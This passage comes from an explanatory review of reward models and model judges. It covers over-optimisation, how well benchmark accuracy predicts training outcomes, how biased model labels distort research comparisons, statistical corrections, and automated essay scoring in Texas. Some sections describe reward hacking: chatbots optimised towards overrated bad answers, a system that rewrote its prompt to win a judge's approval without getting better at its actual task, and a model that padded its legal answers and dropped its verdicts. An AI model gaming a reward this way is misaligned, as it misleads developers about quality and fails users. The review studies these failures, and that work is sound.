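| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer has the highest reward, so as λ approaches zero, the optimised chatbot gives it every time and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40. Most people would still call the reward model an excellent rater model based on the chatbot's ordinary answers, where reward and quality correlate at 0.88 and the model correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers. An evaluator who sampled 100 ordinary answers would have a 13% chance of never seeing the bad one.

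The decline doesn't start immediately. Applying best-of-n to the same three answers gives these results:

| n | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first, selection mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once few fair answers are left to replace, a larger n mainly makes the bad answer more likely to appear among the candidates. From n = 19 onwards, users would be better off with the chatbot's first answer. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the answers were steadily improving.

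Some errors don't produce this rise and fall. If a reward model rates everything 0.2 too high, its ranking is still perfect and optimisation does no harm. Wahi works through an example with five possible answers, whose average quality is 0.31 before optimisation. One reward model overrates two answers that together make up 4% of the chatbot's responses. Best-of-n with this model raises average quality to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. The other reward model overrates a worthless answer that the chatbot already gives half the time, and quality declines from the start. An ordinary agreement study would probably catch the second model's flaw, since it affects half the sample, but could easily miss the first model's.

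The drift penalty limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the error (reward minus quality) varies by at most M across answers. Wahi shows that optimisation can then increase the average error by no more than M√(KL/2). This limit can be very loose. For the best of 16 in Gans's example, it allows an increase of 0.37, while the actual increase is 0.05. A small drift can still do harm, because an overrated answer may already be common, as in Wahi's second case.

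Scoring answers with several reward models helps if the models overrate different answers, but Wahi points out that repeated optimisation can find answers they all overrate.

Developers can also over-optimise without training a model or choosing among many answers. Wahi describes a commercial system that repeatedly revised its own prompt to raise its pass rate with a language-model judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not improve.

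### From human raters to a "gold" model

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported over-optimisation with real human raters. The researchers trained models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly, and varied how far the models could drift from their starting point. People then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, people's approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher rewards got lower approval. This is the most direct kind of evidence, because people judged the optimised outputs themselves.

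Tracing the whole curve this way requires new human ratings at every stage, for every reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to its choices. They optimised answers for a proxy's score and had the gold model score the results. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold score followed

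- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes the early gain and β the over-optimisation. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5.

The design made over-optimisation easy to measure, but the gold model is itself a rater model. A proxy that copied it perfectly would never appear to over-optimise, even if the gold model overrated long answers and the chatbot's answers kept getting longer. The curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not any errors the gold model itself makes in representing people.

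### How much preference data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a less regular pattern for the amount of preference data than for the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed a law for it. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

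gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The bound combines two limits, the first from drift and the second from data. When n is large, the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Choosing it causes a drift of roughly log n, so a drift of KL allows a gain of about σ√(2KL). For the second limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so nobody using them can expect to do better than the best of those 2M. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

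The bound alone implies that quality will level off, not that it will fall. In the proof, the ideal reward model gives each answer its expected quality given the data, so an answer that the data don't cover gets an average score. A neural network might give the same answer a very high score, and optimisation would then find it. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the drift budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget can't raise quality further and risks over-optimisation.

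The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which provided up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the gold model's choices, log M fitted the smallest proxy's results very slightly better. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is strong, but the evidence for √(log M) specifically is weaker, although it fitted the two larger proxies' results better than log M when there was no noise.

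Each question contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two questions and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied questions. The gains are also the largest each proxy could have given, because the researchers picked the n at which the gold score peaked. A developer with only the proxy would need people, or some other independent check, to find that peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with chatbots trained on the reward, to future work.

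### Lawyerly answers without a verdict

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a weighted sum of three features, each measured relative to the untrained model's answers: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and length (0.3). The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. They tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

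| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a clear yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when there was a clear answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell by 0.43, but the model had stopped giving verdicts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it became worse at law. The prompt required the answer at the end, and the experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which probably often cut off the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. Running the trained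 model again with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

The higher accuracy among clear answers is based on only about 35 responses, with a confidence interval from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, this accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, based on five answers. The study used one model and one training run.

Nobody fitted this reward to human ratings, so the study can't show how a fitted reward model would behave. Raters would presumably mark down a response with no verdict, and a model fitted to their choices might learn to do the same. This reward is most like essay scorers whose weights experts set by hand. The experiment shows how quickly training can break the usual link between such surface features and accuracy. On the smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training.

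Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect answers that merely look expert. It proved useless because it depended mostly on length, which the training had increased most. Their check on citations also failed, because all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's answers on the smaller set had a plausible form, and only a search of a case database could have shown which were real. A measure meant to detect over-optimisation has to depend on something that the reward model does not already reward.

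### Does accuracy on held-out preferences predict the result?

Developers choosing between reward models usually compare their accuracy on held-out preferences, which are sets of answers that have a known best answer and were not used to fit the models. Accuracy is the share of these sets in which the reward model scores the best answer highest. If accuracy predicted how good the optimised chatbot would be, developers could skip most of the expensive training runs. Three recent studies reach different conclusions about whether it does.

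| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Who or what judged the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven tests, mostly with checkable answers | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Nine tests | Little relationship above a low threshold |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best of 16 | A language-model judge | 0.26 |
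| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | A language-model judge | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The 0.87 figure is an ordinary correlation and the others are rank correlations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 questions on six subjects, such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues found that these scores predicted best-of-16 results well. They then trained a chatbot with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced poor chatbots, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved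 the chatbot. These had either started from a different version of the underlying language model or been trained on different questions from the chatbot.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers, one written to meet the user's needs and the other to ignore them. The most accurate model reached 76%. The researchers call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a chatbot, and it did predict better than two earlier personalised benchmarks. But they compared only six reward models, and a random ranking of six would reach a correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four. Their narrow confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy, measured on hundreds of pairs, and don't account for the small number of models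 compared.

In that study, people rated answers only before the optimisation. They scored both answers in every pair for quality and for fit with the user's needs, and the language-model judge preferred the same answer as they did in 97.5% of pairs. But these pairs were easy to judge, because people gave the intended answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the others about 1.5. The answers that a chatbot gives after training with two decent reward models are likely to be much closer together, so agreement on the easy pairs is weak evidence that the judge can rank them.

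### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, question the assumption that every error in a reward model does harm. They analyse policy gradient, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning for chatbots. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own separate parameters, training changes the logarithm of an answer's weight at a rate of

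probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

An answer that the chatbot rarely gives therefore gains slowly, however good it is.

A chatbot might give an excellent answer with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8 in 30%, and bad ones with a reward of −1 in 69%, for an average reward of −0.44. During training, the excellent answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, 26 times as fast. Soon the chatbot gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, leaving little variety from which to learn anything better. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer's growth rate becomes slightly negative, and the chatbot learns to give the excellent answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily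 long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

They also prove that errors on very improbable answers make almost no difference to training of limited length, but such errors can matter in best-of-n. In Gans's example with three answers, the bad answer has the highest reward, but the chatbot gives it only 2% of the time. By the formula above, the good answer's probability initially grows 19 times as fast as the bad answer's, so training could stop with an excellent chatbot, whereas best-of-256 would select the bad answer almost every time.

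To test whether this matters in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would produce the largest gain. A version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4. The theory thus seems to leave most of the problem unsolved. The main experiment again used a reward model's score as the "true" quality, though the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

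### What reconciles the results

Best-of-n is nearly the same task as the benchmark. In both, the reward model picks from a few answers by a fixed chatbot, and only the order of the scores matters. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Halving every score would not change accuracy or best-of-n results, but would have the same effect on penalised training as doubling λ. Malik and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both cite earlier work in which reward models that gave a chatbot's answers very similar scores worked poorly for training, however accurate they were.

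The range of reward models in a study also affects how well accuracy appears to predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among competent reward models, accuracy had little to do with the results of training. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether accuracy predicts success, without either being wrong, if one includes several very bad reward models and the other only good ones. Malik and colleagues also counted only the best version of the chatbot from each training run, so their results would not reflect a steep decline later in the run.

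Mismatched lineage and unfamiliar questions explain some of the remaining failures. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, mismatched lineage did the most damage, and changing the drift penalty didn't remove that damage. Perhaps a reward model scores answers more reliably when they resemble text its own underlying model would write. Shang and colleagues used the same 13 reward models on chatbots from three different families, so many of their pairings must have crossed lineages, which may be one reason for their weak correlations. Unfamiliar questions can't be the whole explanation, because their main experiment measured accuracy on the same questions used for training, and accuracy still predicted poorly.

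The distinction between best-of-n and training does not explain every result. In Ma and colleagues' study, where the goal was to suit individual users and the chatbot was very small, accuracy predicted best-of-16 results poorly. The study had six reward models, so this may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that high scores on mathematics or factual questions, which have one right answer, transfer more easily than high scores on matters of taste.

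Developers can reasonably use accuracy on held-out preferences to discard bad reward models, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones. Malik and colleagues suggest applying the data and training method of their top-ranked reward model to the language model that the developer intends to train, rather than simply downloading that reward model. The developer would still need people to rate answers from several stages of training to know when to stop, as in the 2020 summarisation study.

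## Studies of averages and comparisons computed from model ratings

A developer who tracks a chatbot through training can tolerate some wrong ratings if the average at each stage is right. Social scientists who use a language model to label thousands of speeches can likewise tolerate some wrong labels if the comparison between two parties is right. But a model can label most items correctly and still get the comparison wrong.

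### A reversed comparison at 90% accuracy

In this invented example, teachers and a model each decide which of 2,000 essays pass.

| | Course A | Course B | Both courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Essays the teachers pass | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Of these, essays the model fails | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Essays the teachers fail but the model passes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Essays the model passes | 500 | 600 | 1,100 |

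The model agrees with the teachers on 90% of the essays from each course, its overall pass rate matches theirs exactly, and Cohen's kappa is 0.80. Yet it gives course B a pass rate ten points higher than course A's, while the teachers' ratings put course A ten points higher. This could happen if course B taught students to pad their essays and the model gave padded essays higher ratings.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows algebraically that, for two groups of equal size, if the model's average error is higher by δ in one group than in the other, the estimated difference between them is wrong by δ, even when the errors average zero overall. Here the average error is −10 points for course A and +10 for course B, so δ is 20 points, and A's ten-point lead appears as a ten-point deficit.

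Random errors distort the comparison less. If the model got a random 10% of the essays wrong, it would pass about 580 from course A and 500 from course B. The gap would shrink from ten percentage points to eight, but course A would still have the higher pass rate.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the problem with 10,000 imaginary patient records, each labelled for whether it mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. Labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were almost 94% accurate, but their errors depended on treatment. The set that missed side effects mainly among treated patients gave an estimate of 0.37, and the set that missed them mainly among untreated patients gave 1.43. Both estimates were further from the true value than the one from the labels with random errors, even though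 those labels were less accurate.

They also had eight language models rescore essays from a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American children in first and second grade. Human scores had given an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35. If the effect is in standard deviations, some shrinkage is expected because noise widens the spread of the scores. A model whose scores were just the human scores plus noise, and correlated with them at 0.7, would give an effect of about 0.31. Noise doesn't explain the differences between models, because the model with the largest effect correlated with the human scores at 0.65, while the one that correlated best, at 0.73, gave a smaller effect.

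A second reanalysis looked at a study which had found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Two of the eight models reversed this result. Agreement was poor, with any two sets of labels differing on at least 29% of the news items, so an ordinary agreement study would have given some warning. In other cases, there may be no human ratings to check against. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, had three models rate how exposed different jobs are to AI. The highest average exposure from any model was 3.6 times the lowest, and an estimated effect on American counties was either significantly negative or slightly positive, depending on the model.

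### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published data sets and had 18 language models redo them with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might have about these texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and treated the results from the human labels as correct.

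| Labels | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Larger models missed fewer real differences but produced false ones about as often as the smallest. Random labels produced far fewer false differences than any model, which suggests the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

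The main error rates partly reflect the use of a significance threshold. If a p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the study counts an error, although the two results are nearly the same. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels gave a significant difference almost 70% of the time. But a small shift across the threshold can't turn a significant difference into a significant one in the opposite direction. The models are also old, and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which is too short for reasoning, so current models would probably do better.

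Baumann and colleagues looked for signs that could warn a researcher of a wrong conclusion. Accuracy helped somewhat to predict errors, but some combinations of model and prompt with scores of about 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Prompt wording explained very little of the variation in error rate, and agreement among human labellers had no clear relationship to it. A model that passed the Alternative Annotator Test could still produce wrong conclusions.

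A dishonest researcher could produce many more false results by trying many models and prompts and reporting the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. The figure was 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to using a model that doesn't exist yet. In the paper's own preregistered test, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result with an earlier model did not produce one with the next eligible model. Committing in advance prevents researchers from picking a model to suit their hypothesis, but a model chosen in good faith can still make different errors in different groups.

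### Correcting an average

The remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the items and use it to estimate the model's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a mean, the formula is

corrected mean = model's mean on the large set − (model's mean on the sample − human mean on the sample)

For example, suppose a model judge passes 70% of 10,000 chatbot answers. On a random sample of 200 more answers from the same source, the judge passes 72% and people pass 64%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 8 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is 62%.

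The result is lower than the human figure of 0.64 because the judge passed a larger share of answers in the sample than in the large set. The sample probably contained slightly better answers than usual, so the human figure is probably a little high. The correction requires no assumption about why or how often the judge makes errors, but the sample must be random. The first 200 answers, or those that look suspicious, can't be used as the sample.

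The margin of error depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on their average size. If the judge passed 22 answers in the sample that people failed, and failed six that people passed, the 95% confidence interval is 0.62 ± 0.05. The 200 human ratings alone give an interval of 0.64 ± 0.07.

With a poor judge, this correction can be less precise than the human ratings alone. If the judge's ratings and the human ratings have the same spread, that happens when they correlate below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids the problem by giving the judge's ratings a weight λ:

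corrected mean = human mean on the sample + λ × (model's mean on the large set − model's mean on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 0.625.

With the best weight and a very large number of model ratings, n human ratings give an estimate as precise as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human ratings would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and model ratings. This is because the model ratings can predict a share ρ² of the variance in the human ratings, and only the rest contributes to the sampling error.

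| Correlation between judge and people | What 200 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 220 |
| 0.5 | about 270 |
| 0.7 | about 390 |
| 0.9 | about 1,050 |

The model judges of the Brazilian practice essays correlated with human scores at about 0.5, so combining their scores with 200 human ratings would give an estimate only as precise as about 270 human ratings alone, however many essays the judges scored. Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study. If a judge correlates with human raters at 0.7, an evaluation that would need 400 human ratings without the judge needs about 200 with it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops this kind of planning and recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of item where judge and human ratings are less closely related.

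### Correcting a comparison or a regression

Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed design-based supervised learning, which applies the same idea to regressions. It gives each text a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (R ÷ π) × (human label − prediction)

The prediction is an estimate of the human label from the model's label and other known features. R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for human labelling. If people label one text in ten and the prediction for an essay is 0.8, the corrected label is 0.8 if nobody marks the essay, 2.8 if a teacher passes it and −7.2 if a teacher fails it. These numbers can't be used to grade individual students, but each human-labelled text stands in for ten, so over repeated random samples the average corrected label in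 every group matches the average human label. The researcher can therefore use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression.

In the example with two courses, teachers might mark 100 randomly chosen essays from each. They would find about ten essays from course A that the model had wrongly failed and ten from course B that it had wrongly passed. The correction restores course A's lead of ten points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The teachers' 200 marks alone would give a margin of about 13 points.

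On 18 social science tasks, Egami and colleagues found little bias in the corrected estimates, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Baumann and colleagues' tests were less encouraging, because the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. The corrections did reduce false differences. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave a false-difference rate of 30% to 38%. Corrected regressions gave a much lower rate, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to about 5% with only 100 human labels.

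The correction isn't really responsible for much of that increase. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of doubtful labels as if they were certain, so it reports many differences, some of which happen to be real. More troubling, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave an overall error rate of about 20%, which was lower on average than the rate for every method that used a model. In theory, a well-weighted correction should never do worse than the human labels alone, but researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds noise. A researcher with several hundred human labels and a mediocre model may therefore get equally good results without the model.

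### The limit on savings

Developers would most like to save on human ratings when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) proves that the savings are small in this case. Its main theorem, which covers right-or-wrong scores and random sampling, shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the new model's answers are. By the formula above, the judge can then at most halve the number of human ratings needed for the same precision. No other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

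Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge spots all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so its verdicts, like the model's answers, are 90% correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, and combining the verdicts with 200 human ratings gives an estimate as precise as 360 human ratings alone would. If the judge instead spots only half the wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, its verdicts are still 90% correct, but the combined estimate is only as precise as one from about 250 human ratings.

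A judge that passed everything would also be correct 90% of the time here, but it would save no human labelling. The theorem therefore applies to yes-or-no labels generally. If 95% of comments are harmless and a judge matches human labels on 94% of all comments, it can at most double the value of the human labels.

Using a better judge raises the limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could cut the number of human ratings needed by up to a factor of four. In their experiments on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts cut the number by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead helped a little. Larger reductions are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

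Relying on model ratings without any human ratings is unsafe. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with human ratings 90% of the time may overrate one chatbot by ten points and underrate another by ten. Without further information, it can therefore only rank chatbots whose true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so ranking them would require agreement above 99%.

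### Choosing what people rate

Using the judge's scores to select answers for human rating can provide much of the benefit of the correction. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten bins by the judge's score, then had people rate the same proportion of each bin. They averaged the human ratings, weighting each bin by its size. In their main tests, which used human ratings for a quarter of the items, adding the best correction of the kind described above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the judge's scores had already been used to balance the sample. This sampling method is probably the best starting point for a team without a statistician, since it needs no fitted weight.

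More elaborate sampling has risks. Some methods collect fewer human ratings for items where the judge is confident, which backfires if people disagree about those items. Others use early human ratings to decide where to collect more. On one data set this gave more accurate averages for most systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate averages also didn't always help to pick the best system.

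Several other papers adapt the corrections to how evaluators work. Evaluators often check results as they arrive and stop when the answer looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever they stop. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes determine which chatbots people compare next. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that corrected regressions can be more precise if researchers keep the model's probability for each label instead of only the most likely label. In an industrial application, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction to search results, where people rate single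 documents but the score is for a whole query, and tests it in a live experiment.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, estimate the models' error rates without any human labels, using the pattern of agreement among three or more models. Their method assumes that the models' errors are independent of one another, given the true label and measured features of the text. This is a strong assumption for language models, which learn from similar data. For example, the 16 models that rated mathematics lessons agreed with one another more than with trained observers. With more than three models, researchers can test some consequences of the assumption, but an error common to all the models could still look like the true label.

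### What the corrected figure estimates

All the corrections that use human ratings estimate the average that the same kind of raters would have given if they had rated everything. In the chatbot example, 0.62 estimates the share of answers that people would pass. If people pass 5% of answers only because they sound confident, the corrected figure includes those answers. Any bias the model shares with the human raters therefore remains, and a narrower confidence interval may make the biased figure look more trustworthy. A corrected comparison of two chatbots will also favour the one whose answers benefit more from the raters' bias, which is one way the surrogate conditions can fail.

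The correction can even make a figure less valid. Correcting the models' count of teachers' messages on English language arts towards the human coders' count would have restored the coders' narrow interpretation, which the independent expert mostly rejected.

More accurate human labels for the sample can reduce this problem. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary coders label a random sample of texts and a more careful adjudicator review a random part of it. They use the adjudicator's labels to correct the coders' labels, which they then use to correct the model's. In their experiments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. Chew and Williams acknowledge that the result is still only as good as the adjudicator.

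However, the formulas don't require the standard to be a human opinion. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed their method for scientific measurements, in fields such as astronomy and the study of proteins. A company could follow up with 200 randomly chosen customers to find out whether the chatbot had solved their problem, and use those outcomes in place of ratings. The corrected average would then estimate the share of problems solved. The company would save less, because the judge's ratings would probably correlate less well with that outcome than with people's ratings.

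## Rater models in use: school tests, search engines and chatbots

School systems, search companies and chatbot developers already rely on rater models. Some have published accounts of what the models replaced, how the models were checked and how problems were found.

### Written answers in Texas

In 2023, Texas redesigned its state school tests, the STAAR, to include six to seven times as many questions that students answer in their own words. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 because a scoring engine had taken over most of the work. The Austin Chronicle puts the reduction at almost 10,000 people and the saving at about $9.8 million. The engine was built specifically to score essays and was fitted to human scores. It uses features such as spelling, sentence variety and measures of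 meaning.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how a scoring engine scored all 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. People then scored 28% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. Where people scored an answer, their score was final. About a third of the answers they scored were a random sample. The rest had unusual features or a low estimated chance that the engine's score would match a human score. Soon after the tests closed, the contractors refitted the engine to part of the random sample and rescored every answer.

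The engine met the usual thresholds for essay scorers on every question. For short answers, its weighted kappa with human scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.82 between two people. For essays, which receive one score for ideas (0 to 6) and another for conventions such as grammar (0 to 4), kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. However, the engine gave exactly the same essay score as people only 49% to 61% of the time, and was at least two points off 7% to 13% of the time.

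Those figures leave out essays that automatically got a zero under fixed rules, for example because they had eight words or fewer or were mostly copied text. No person scored these essays, which made up about 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays. People would probably have given most of them a zero too, but the agreement figures don't show this.

School districts objected to the number of zeros, and some sued. Districts also asked the state to have people rescore their students' answers. In 2025, 35% of the 5,420 tests that Dallas submitted came back with higher scores (The Dallas Morning News, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). Statewide, the figure was 28% of about 21,600. In spring 2026, requests rose to 64,489, and more than 13,300 scores, or about 21%, went up (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026).

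These rates don't show that the engine marks too harshly. Rescoring can't lower a score, and districts choose which tests to submit, knowing they will pay $50 for each test whose score doesn't change. In 2024, the engine disagreed with a human scorer on 40% to 50% of essays. If the engine had no bias, a person rescoring randomly chosen essays would raise 20% to 25% of the scores on each scale. Random disagreement could therefore account for most of the statewide increases.

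The 2026 figures also cast doubt on the idea that the engine is the main problem. People had given 42% of the scores that were later raised, although they score only about a quarter of the answers. An answer first scored by a person was therefore about twice as likely to have its score raised as one first scored by the engine. This doesn't show that the engine is more accurate than people, because people get the answers that are hardest to score.

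The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by chance. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, with nearly 40% rising by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. One possible cause is the rules for automatic zeros, which affected third grade most in 2024. Correcting a zero wrongly given to a decent essay would raise its score a lot. This is a guess, but the agency could check it by counting how many of the raised scores had started as automatic zeros.

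The agency replied that districts had appealed both human and machine scores, and that the discrepancies reflected how judgements of writing vary. A state court ruled against the districts in July 2025. The court reasoned that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. That is true of a single rescoring, but several experts scoring the same essays without knowing the earlier scores would give a much better estimate of the true score.

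Small differences in scoring can change whether a student passes and how a school is rated. At one Dallas high school, rescoring moved seven students from failing their English test to passing it. In Arlington, 38 schools received higher ratings. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to a bulletin from the Texas Education Agency (2026). This targets cases where an error is most likely to matter, but it does not correct errors that put students just above a boundary.

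In September 2026, the state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, but The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had not scored any of the answers involved. They were brief typed answers, such as a word or a number, and experts found during an annual review that the original rules were too strict. The agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" instead of "first".

### A technical fault in Massachusetts

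Massachusetts considered automated essay scoring because it could return results sooner, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). In grades 3 to 8, an automated engine now scores every essay and people also score 10% of them as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person.

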